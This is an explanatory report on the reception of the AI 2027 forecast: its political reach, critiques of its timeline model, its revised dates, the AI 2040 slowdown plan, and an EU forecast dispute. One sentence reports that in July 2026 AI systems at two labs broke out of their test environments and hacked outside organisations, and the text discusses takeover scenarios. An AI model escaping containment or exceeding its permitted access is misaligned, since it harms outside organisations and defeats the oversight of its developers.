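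In a review of AI 2027's first weeks, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported 166,000 views of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, appearances on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show and on Lawfare, and talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. One YouTuber went through the scenario page by page, declined to give an opinion and received 575 comments. A bar in San Francisco showed a meme about it at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour". Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said it had about a million visitors in the first few weeks, a very large number for a text of about 50 pages. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that it "blew up bigger than expected".

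Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, gave AI 2027 its best-known endorsement. He recommended the scenario because it could help people notice important questions, but he did not commit himself to its date, adding that "nobody has a crystal ball". The host of Doom Debates, who is more worried than the authors, called the scenario a masterpiece. The pollster Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova, both serious poker players, spent part of their podcast arguing over whether an AI could manipulate people as well as the scenario supposes. The authors replied that their overall forecast did not depend on that ability.

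A few sceptics bet against *AI 2027*. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. The researcher Jan Kulveit risked $800 to win $100 that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate, as of April 2028, than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. The bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89% sure. The member of the team who reported the bet thought it favoured Kulveit.

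### What Vance told Douthat

Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV and released the conversation on 21 May, six days after releasing his interview with Kokotajlo. Most of *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025) concerns religion, immigration and trade. In *AI #117*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the passages about AI.

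Douthat first asked about jobs. Vance was relaxed, and expected "a relatively slow pace of change". He pointed out that there are more bank tellers now than when the cash machine was invented, and thought truck drivers might end up with more sleep and higher wages. He worried more that teenagers might come to prefer chatbots to each other. On security, he said people might wake up "very soon" to find that no bank account was safe, or that AI had disrupted communications in space. He then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he had not listened to the podcast. Douthat told him that anyone who had read the paper had the gist, and moved on to his last question.

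Vance did not name the paper, but Douthat had just interviewed Kokotajlo, and nobody seems to doubt which one Vance meant. Fourteen months later, Axios' *First look* (2026) still introduced *AI 2027* as something Vance had read. Douthat never asked Vance what he thought of it. The rest of his interview suggests that Vance had not accepted its timetable, because he predicted slow change and better hours for truck drivers, which is hard to reconcile with expecting AI to outdo people at nearly everything by 2028.

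Douthat's last question was whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way, short of "the ultimate Skynet scenario". When he began to add something about "the arms race component", Vance broke in to say that he did not know and that it was a good question. Part of the difficulty, Vance said, was that China might not pause as well, "and then we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.?" He said the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI but the Church was, and he prayed that Pope Leo would take up the task.

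### A safety warning or a race story

People who worry about loss of control could find this encouraging. Mowshowitz found Vance's comments on trucks absurd but thought his answer on a pause was far better than he had expected. He read it as an opening bid, in which Vance would consider a pause if it were necessary and China paused too. Vance's earlier statements support that reading to some extent. At a Paris summit in February 2025, he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*). He had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). Three months later he was willing to discuss in public what the government would do if AI escaped control.

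Others thought he had taken away a different message from the one the authors intended. For most of its length, *AI 2027* is a thriller about a contest with China, with stolen models, cyberattacks and a rival always a few months behind. Readers who have never thought about an AI system's goals will find the rival much easier to picture. The slowdown ending may even reinforce the idea that a lead is what matters, since the company that stops to fix its AI is American and has time to do so because it is ahead. Aschenbrenner had drawn much the same conclusion about the value of a lead. On this view, politicians who have to choose between a pause and losing to China will always reject the pause, so *AI 2027* harmed its own cause by presenting that choice.

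AI 2027 was certainly not meant to encourage a race with China. It gives the name "race" to the ending in which everyone loses, and says that the scenario is neither a recommendation nor an exhortation. But many of the early objections to it were about China. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought it underestimated the chance that China would catch up, and so many people agreed with him that Kokotajlo and colleagues planned a separate post to defend their view. Another critic, Max Harms, denied that China would clearly fall behind. Alexander had foreseen the political difficulty, writing that once AI became good at hacking, people who wanted a pause would be told that America could not let China's automated hackers get ahead.

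The race reading fits Vance's answer slightly better, because he asked what would happen if China did not pause but did not mention a deal between the two countries, which both endings of *AI 2027* include. Yet he did not need the scenario to think about China. American officials had seen new technologies as a contest with China for years, a commission had already told Congress to race for AGI, and Douthat had brought up both the arms race and the pause. The exchange therefore shows that a vice president would take a question about loss of control seriously when someone asked it, but not that the scenario had led him to raise it himself.

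Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* was less charitable. It criticised how Vance had talked about AI with Douthat, and urged voters to look for leaders who are thoughtful about the subject.

### Traces in Congress and the White House

Five weeks after the interview, on 25 June 2025, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the strategic surprise that could follow if AI automated research and development, the central event of *AI 2027*. *Congress asks better questions* quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Beall (2025), a witness, told members that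 the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one towards superintelligence.

This shows that the subject had reached Congress, but not how it got there. Members could have heard about automated research from many other sources, including the AI companies, which were openly trying to achieve it. The old concerns also remained prominent. In the transcript published by the U.S. Congress (2025), the chairman, John Moolenaar, recalls the Cold War and asks how America can stay ahead in "this defining race". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that he and Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill around the same time. It would have banned the government from using Chinese AI models and did not address machines escaping control. Kokotajlo later testified to the Senate himself, though by then other warnings had changed the debate.

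Vance has talked about AI often since the interview, and his worries have stayed much the same. He told Glenn Beck that America was probably 12 months ahead of China, "maybe two years", and might never regain its edge if China caught up, The Blaze reported. In 2026 he told Air Force Academy graduates that people, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. That September he told a Christian podcaster that he sensed "spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he was referring to a burial ceremony for a retired model, and he also called it "kind of satanic" to ask AI for marital advice. These remarks follow his comments in Rome about teenagers and chatbots. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) said it was unclear how his ideas would translate into policy.

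Later that month the heads of leading AI companies warned that development was moving too fast. This was close to the situation Douthat had described, and better in one respect, since the companies themselves were now asking for restraint. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Vance said Americans should not be scared, and that companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked to him like a Trojan horse. On 29 September, after a White House meeting with technology executives, he complained of "doomerism" and said of a takeover by Skynet, "that's just not gonna happen". This did not strictly contradict what he had said in Rome, because Douthat had excluded Skynet from his question. *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (IANS, 2026) also reports that he named hacking as the most obvious danger from advanced models. He wanted to rely on competition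 and existing product liability law before building "a massive new regulatory regime". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) likewise reports that he praised working with the companies rather than regulating them.

Hacking is the only danger common to the scenario, the interview in Rome and Vance's position in late 2026. Alexander also expected it to be the first danger to frighten people. By late 2026, though, Vance did not need the scenario to learn about it, because in July AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations.

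The administration did become more careful. In June 2026 it issued an executive order on AI security and a presidential memorandum on national security. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes them as a turn away from the relatively hands-off approach it had first taken toward the companies. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. An American president could eventually learn from such talks whether China would join a pause, which was Vance's question in Rome. But these steps came more than a year after the scenario, when both governments had far more capable models to think about, and there is no sign that officials acted because of the scenario.

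### Attention without a campaign

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog, where Kokotajlo's team publishes, wrote that Vance already knew about *AI 2027* and asked whether anything had changed.

One explanation is that nobody followed the scenario with a sustained campaign. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that even persuading the president would not be enough, because between 100 and 1,000 people together determine how much political will there is, and the work of convincing them has barely begun. People who lobby Congress for AI safety laws similarly say that politicians do not usually act on a danger they have read about until someone visits their office, explains it and gives them something to do about it. In the spring of 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues had no such proposal ready. They wrote that they "may also start working on some policy recommendations" and that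 much of the detail remained to be hammered out. In Kingdon's terms, they had supplied a problem without a policy just when a vice president was paying attention.

Alexander put less weight on politics because he thought that if events went as fast as in the story, there would be no time for a grassroots campaign or legislation, and safety would depend on perhaps ten people inside the leading company. On this view, who came to the AI 2027 team's talk at OpenAI matters more than Vance does.

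The software writer Patrick McKenzie, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that senior politicians and their staff will read something regardless, and that a careful essay may be better for them than a cable news guest. An essay is also cheap to produce and can reach officials who would never meet with a small research group. *Situational Awareness* had reached Ivanka Trump in the same way.

Kokotajlo's team kept running its war games and invited people who work on AI policy to take part. The team published *AI 2040* in July 2026, fifteen months after *AI 2027*, the scenario Vance had read. *AI 2040* sets out a policy for governments to adopt.

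## Researchers' objections to AI 2027 and the effect of its changing dates

Critics found mistakes in the mathematics behind *AI 2027* and doubted that capable AI would transform the world as quickly as it does in the story. Kokotajlo's team admitted several of the mistakes but stood by its main conclusion that 2027 was a serious possibility. The team moved its dates later during 2025, and by January 2026 newspapers were telling readers that an expert had delayed the end of humanity.

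### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a review of the code behind the scenario. The code estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, and one of its two methods starts from METR's measurements of "time horizon". METR gives AI models tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes successfully 80% of the time.

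The team put that horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumed its next doubling would take 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Lifland chose ten years. They put about 40% probability on an "exponential" curve, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40% on a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

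The trouble lies in the superexponential curve. Its doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. Because each period is nine-tenths of the previous one, even infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, which is 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore passes every possible length, including a trillion years, before the end of 2029. As a formula:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

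Here H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time, α the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last (0.1) and t the time elapsed. The exponent is negative, about −6.6, so the horizon grows as the bracket shrinks and becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/α. That time does not depend on the starting horizon.

The table applies the team's central values to both curves, with a 2,000-hour working year and no allowance for AI speeding up its own development.

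| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | just under 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, Lifland's target is 80 times longer than Jurkovic's but takes only eight months more to reach. Starting from a horizon 60 billion times shorter adds about 15 months. Peter Johnson, a reader who tried something similar with the full simulation, found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. He complained that in the model even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that they had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way", but replied that it was never meant for such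 weak systems, because the reasons to expect accelerating growth apply only to systems about as capable as today's.

Their main reason was that long tasks may differ from each other less than short ones do. Someone who can manage a week-long project may need few extra skills to manage a year-long one, whereas going from an hour to a week requires many. titotal suspected the reverse, since an amateur can get through a week-long job by following tutorials, and AI models have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from. Lifland answered that the argument becomes stronger at very long horizons, but neither had data that could settle the disagreement.

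The existing measurements could not settle the question either. titotal found that two different accelerating curves fit METR's 11 data points about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, and the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to 2035, or never.

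The team's preferred method appeared to rest on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation never used the fit. The forecasters entered their own estimates instead. The team had also widely shared a graph that the model had not produced. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%.

Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the model, promised to correct the write-up and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He defended using judgement where data were missing, called the forecast the best available and challenged others to do better. His revised model gave a median arrival date of 2029 or 2030 for the superhuman coder, depending on the method, but still gave a roughly 25 to 40% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027.

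Other readers disagreed about how much this mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* defended the team, arguing that titotal had demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models*, which praised the critique, reports that its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the simulation, because the curve looked suspicious.

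titotal's critique does not show that 2027 was wrong. It shows that the date came mostly from the forecasters' judgement, and that the simulation made this judgement look like a measurement. Judgement from people with good forecasting records is still evidence, but a reader who trusted *AI 2027* because of its graphs was trusting the wrong thing. titotal objected most to people who were "basing life decisions" on such a model, and advised them to make plans that would survive being badly wrong about the date.

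### Whether faster coding means faster research

Even if a superhuman coder arrived on time, the scenario would still depend on it producing superintelligence within about a year. Steve Newman, a software engineer, called this a bet against Amdahl's law, a computing rule that the steps that don't speed up limit how fast a whole process can run. If 5% of the work cannot go any faster, the whole process can run at most 20 times as fast. The team had estimated that researchers without AI help would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence, so nearly every step of research would have to speed up enormously.

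Running experiments is the step of AI research most likely to stay slow, because it takes chips as well as ideas. Adding 200,000 tireless AI programmers would mostly lengthen the wait for chips. In *AI 2027*, research goes 5 times as fast with the superhuman coder, 25 times as fast with the AI researcher that follows and 250 times as fast with its successor. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* (2025) estimated the gain from the coder at between 20% and threefold. According to the review, AI companies already have more ideas than they can test, and results from small experiments often fail to hold in large models.

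Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2040*. He argued that Newman's point no longer applies once AI is better than the best people at every part of research, because no step then has to wait for a human. He took the shortage of chips more seriously, but answered that researchers differ greatly in how much they learn from the same computing power, and that an AI with much better judgement than any of them might make each experiment over 100 times as useful. That extrapolates far beyond anything anyone has observed, and Greenblatt himself said the key question is how far good judgement can make up for scarce chips.

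### Marcus and the charge of fiction

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of claims about language models, called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that he dismissed some of the scenario's conclusions as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". He said events could conceivably go as described, but thought it vastly more likely that they would not.

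Kokotajlo's team would accept much of this. They say on the scenario's website that they set themselves "an impossible task", like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They think the attempt is worthwhile for the same reason that armed forces rehearse a war over Taiwan, and they wanted concrete predictions so that others could judge later who was right. No detailed scenario is likely to come true exactly, so Marcus could refute the forecast only by showing that AGI by about 2027 was very unlikely.

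In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus also repeated the charge that such stories are "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors who think AGI is imminent will give those companies more money. This effect is plausible, since frightening claims about a product can also advertise its power. But it has no bearing on whether the forecast is accurate, and a company would be unlikely to commission a story in which its own product kills everyone.

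### AI as a normal technology

On 15 April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published a rival account of the future, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world while people stayed in charge. They meant the title as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat AI.

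Their argument separates stages that short-timeline forecasts tend to treat as one. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan used the example of a language model, which is an invention. A code editor built on the model is a product, and adoption begins when people use the editor to make simple apps. People and institutions reorganise around what the technology allows only after that. The stages move at different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail capability by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and regulators change slowly. Exam and benchmark scores measure progress at the first stage and are a poor guide to the rest.

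Kokotajlo's team answered this kind of objection in a reply to the policy writer Anton Leicht, who had argued that AI companies would need widespread, profitable use of their products to keep investors paying. The team said that in their scenario the decisive advances happen inside one company before most of the world has adopted AI, and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for the single year required. The scenario would therefore be unaffected if hospitals and courts adopted AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

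The dispute therefore depends largely on whether AI research, like medicine, is full of steps that resist automation. If it is, adoption will be gradual there too. AI companies have adopted their own tools very quickly, as Anthropic's figures on code written by Claude indicate. This is evidence against slow adoption in software, but mistakes are easiest to find and fix in code, and fast adoption there does not show that AI can decide what to research.

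*AI 2027* reached a vice president within weeks. No official of that rank has publicly said they read the Princeton essay, but it found an audience among people who draft and study policy. Narayanan and Kapoor say their newsletter has more than 60,000 readers, including policymakers, though a self-reported readership is weak evidence of influence. The World Bank invitation is stronger evidence, because an institution that advises governments chose to hear the argument.

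The essay also gave officials a case for familiar policies. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, a talk by Ali, a policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, used the essay's idea to argue for treating cloud computing as a utility. Three companies control roughly two-thirds of that market, and he proposed rules like those American states and Congress once imposed on railroads, such as a ban on discriminating between customers. A legislator can support such rules without any view about superintelligence. Vance's remarks in Rome about bank tellers and truck drivers were closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than to the scenario he had just read, but many people thought that way before either work existed, so the resemblance doesn't show that he had read the essay.

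### How the dates moved

The year in the scenario's title was already earlier than its authors' medians when it was published. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024, but it slipped to 2028 in February 2025, largely because of the modelling that titotal later criticised. Kokotajlo has said that the team considered moving the whole story back by about a year, but decided that the rewriting would take too long and would not change the implications. A footnote on the website recorded the difference.

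AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median years for AGI that the two main forecasters held at different times:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
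| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In a post that FutureSearch reproduces, Kokotajlo attributed his August revision to "improved timelines models & slightly slower than expected progress in general". Lifland cited corrections to the model. Both still thought a wide range of dates was possible. In June, Lifland gave a median of about 2032 but put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 15 to 20%.

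In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on social media that progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and gave his new estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November, more than seven months after publishing the scenario under a title that gave only the year, the team added a paragraph to its foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". They explained that nobody knows exactly when AGI will arrive, and that 2027 had been the most likely year at publication, though the medians were somewhat later.

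### The reaction to a "postponed" scenario

Marcus announced that the doomsday scenario had "officially been postponed" and that Kokotajlo had come to agree with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. The second claim was barely true, since a median in 2030 means that the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is just under one in two. Marcus then went much further, writing that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was", and that the country had built its policy and economy around a fantasy. Kokotajlo's forecast did not support that certainty, because it still left a substantial chance of AGI before January 2029.

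Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, also noticed the revision. Marcus, who was not a neutral witness, reports in his own words that Krishnan was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods". The reaction matters because Krishnan helped to write the administration's AI policy. He evidently took 2027 as close to a promise. If so, the scenario had reached a second important official, and its revision gave him a reason to distrust the people who wrote it.

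Whether he had been misled is debatable. He could have found the later medians in the footnote, the launch post or several interviews, but the title, the plot and the most widely shared graph all pointed to 2027, and a busy official cannot be expected to look for a footnote. Marcus's claim that national policy depended on the scenario is harder to accept. In 2025 the administration was trying to remove restrictions on AI companies and Vance expected slow change, both of which would be unlikely if they had believed *AI 2027*.

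Newspapers then covered the changed dates in January 2026, after the team released a new forecasting model. *The Guardian* wrote that a leading expert "delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and *The Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* put superintelligence closer to 2034. AI Futures Project complained that these articles compared the old most likely year with a new median, and that several attributed to Kokotajlo the dates produced by Lifland's settings, which the model's website displayed by default. A reader comparing 2034 with 2027 would infer a seven-year delay, but Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years.

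The team conceded that the mistake was easy to make because they had not shown their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They then changed the website to display Kokotajlo's settings. Some reporters had been careful; the Irish Examiner's version of the *Guardian* story, for example, noted that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected AI to take longer.

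The team replied that forecasters should change their numbers when the evidence changes, and that their main claims had stayed the same. They said they had always been highly uncertain, and still thought that AGI might come soon enough to justify preparing for it. One test of honest updating is whether the revisions go in both directions, since a forecaster who always moves the same way should have moved further the first time. Kokotajlo passes this test, as his median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then rose during 2025. In April 2026 AI Futures Project brought forward his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from the late 2029 he had given in January. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) shortened the team's timelines slightly again that summer, and METR's report in November revived talk of 2027. Readers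 who had learned in January that the danger had receded were unlikely to hear about all these later revisions.

### Grading the scenario

A forecast is hard to check if its date can always be revised. AI 2027's predictions for particular months are easier to check, and in February 2026 the team compared those for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each measurable quantity a "pace of progress" score, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

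One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models repair faults in real software. The best score was 72% at the starting point, and *AI 2027* predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, a gain of 13 percentage points. The best score by then was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. By this simple measure, progress ran at about a fifth (0.19) of the predicted pace. By the end of the year the best score had reached 81%, much closer to the 85% predicted for mid-2025 but still below it. A forecast's grade can therefore depend heavily on when someone checks it.

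Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. Averaged by category, progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but the team thought this a worse indicator and led with the lower figure. According to a note added in July 2026, preliminary analysis of newer data suggested a pace of about 75%. The team also judged most of the scenario's descriptions of events to be on schedule, though such judgments leave much more room for generosity.

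In *AI 2027*, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of that pace, the same sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then delayed it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power to slow. At 75% of the pace, the same calculation without the slowdown gives a range of about August 2027 to November 2028.

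The result for time horizons depended on whether METR's measurements were compared with the actual model or with the graph that titotal had criticised. The measurements were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which events moved as fast as in the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the widely shared graph. Someone who had saved the graph in April 2025 would have concluded that progress was a third slower than predicted, although the model was almost exactly right on this measure.

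Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast and chose both the measures and how to combine them, though they published a spreadsheet that lets others redo the calculation. A writer on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world. The team answered that the leading companies' combined revenue, a better guide to real use, had since overtaken the prediction. The scenario's intelligence explosion depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and there the team gave a score of only 17%, mainly because they now think they had overestimated the effect at the start of 2025.

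### From forecast to recommendation

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its second large scenario, *AI 2040*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario was an attempt to supply the policy that *AI 2027* had lacked.

In the story, the United States and China agree to slow down together. Because neither trusts the other, they take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres both sides can inspect. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to build anything decisive with them. The two countries then let AI improve up to a limit that they raise together, until it is about as able as the most gifted people. They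 pause at that level and use the AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe. AI companies have to disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that outsiders can "check the AI company's homework", as Kokotajlo told Axios.

This is a slowdown only compared with the team's other forecasts. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the scenario's economy still roughly doubles every year and that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander described the scenario as a "floor", a standard that voters could compare with politicians' proposals.

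Mowshowitz collected responses to Plan A in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Nate Soares, who favours a complete halt to the development of superintelligence, called the plan the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written. Boaz Barak of OpenAI liked its emphasis on sharing information. The writer Ramez Naam accepted that the plan was meant to avoid tyranny, but called its controls on computing "profoundly authoritarian". The journalist Timothy Lee found the plan so implausible that he did not know where to start, and described a chasm between people who do and do not think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful.

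Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought most of these disagreements depended on whether superintelligence is coming soon. Someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, should find the plan needlessly costly and dangerous, while someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 has reason to consider something like it. Buterin did not know which expectation was right. He suggested that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both more open to a slowdown.

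The plan's politics drew the most doubt. Semafor compared the plan to "a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside self-interest. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complained that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. He also reported that the authors gave their plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". By the time he discussed the plan with Lawfare, he had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

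The move into advocacy could have cost the team credibility as forecasters. Alexander, wary of the attention, had contributed some of the writing but kept his name off the author list, partly to avoid bad publicity. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok said that events had already destroyed "any credibility" the idea of a pause might have had, since AI had become both more capable and safer without one. But he was criticizing the policy, and most of the other critics had never accepted the forecast of early superintelligence. Krishnan's anger, the clearest sign of lost trust among officials, was about a date and came more than seven months before *AI 2040*. Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reports that he had left the White House at the end of June, so the plan came too late to change his advice there.

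Advocacy makes the team's forecasts harder to interpret. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of *AI 2040*, pointed out that readers cannot easily tell which events the authors expect, which they hope for and which they included for realism. The team also has a conflict of interest, because its case for a slowdown is much stronger if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 than in 2050. The team's record is somewhat reassuring. In 2025 they moved their dates later while writing a plan that depended on early ones, and they published a low probability for the plan itself.

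## The European Commission president's 2025 forecast and the scientists who asked her to withdraw it

In a speech about budget rules on 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen said in passing that AI was expected to approach human reasoning in 2026. She is president of the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws and budgets. That November, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the forecast because the Commission had relied partly on the chief executives of companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on.

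### A forecast in a budget speech

In the Commission's prepared text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She did not define human reasoning or say who had expected AI to approach it around 2050.

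She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and officials designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020. They committed 90% of the money at the start, and the provisions for moving money around amounted to less than 4% of the total. Her first example of why this was too rigid was AI, since nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, and her second was natural disasters.

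The old forecast's failure was enough to support her case for keeping money in reserve. If experts' expectations could shift by 24 years in about five years, a reserve made sense whatever the right date was. But she replaced the old date with a new one and stated no uncertainty, which is an odd way to argue for preparing for the unpredictable.

The forecast probably had little effect on the budget itself, which faced pressures unrelated to AI. Von der Leyen had already said that the pandemic, floods in Italy, an earthquake in Croatia and the invasion of Ukraine had pushed the current budget to its limits. The Commission proposed the next budget in July. Euronews (2025) reported that she wanted it to include a larger version of an existing Ukraine fund, which protects payments from individual governments' vetoes, and that the EU would have to start repaying its pandemic debt at about €24 billion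 a year.

### From "some expect" to "we expect"

Von der Leyen had been more careful in *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety* (2023), from an international summit in England. She said she did not know how soon machines would be able to reason. She added that some people said five years and others disagreed.

In February 2025 she gave a closer date but still attributed it to other people. She told a summit in Paris, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." Her budget speech in May described the milestone in the same words, so her staff may well have reused the line. But in May she said "we expect" instead of "some expect", presenting the forecast as the Commission's own.

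In the Paris speech, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she also announced €50 billion for AI, on top of €150 billion that investors and companies had pledged. But she justified the spending mainly by the benefits of using AI in European industry, which do not depend on machines that reason like people.

### The Commission's evidence

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used the EU's access-to-documents rules to ask what the forecast was based on. The Commission took about three months to answer. According to the Italian news report *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (L'Indipendente, 2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. The experts it named were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company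 Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who had recommended *AI 2027*.

The forecast therefore rested at least partly on statements by chief executives. The Commission said it had also used research, but L'Indipendente mentions no particular study. Amodei's "country of geniuses" forecast fits von der Leyen's date well.

The scientists who later criticised von der Leyen left Bengio out when they listed her sources. He is a university professor with no model to sell, so including him would have weakened their charge that she had simply repeated marketing. It would not have refuted the charge, because three of the four people named had a financial interest and one scientist's opinion is not a study.

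On 14 November the Council complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that at least one link in the reply had come from ChatGPT. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a Commission spokesperson responded that staff use AI in their daily work under guidelines and that "there is always human oversight". The link suggests that someone used a chatbot to look for sources, possibly after the speech, but it does not show which sources von der Leyen's speechwriters used in May.

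### The open letter and the reply

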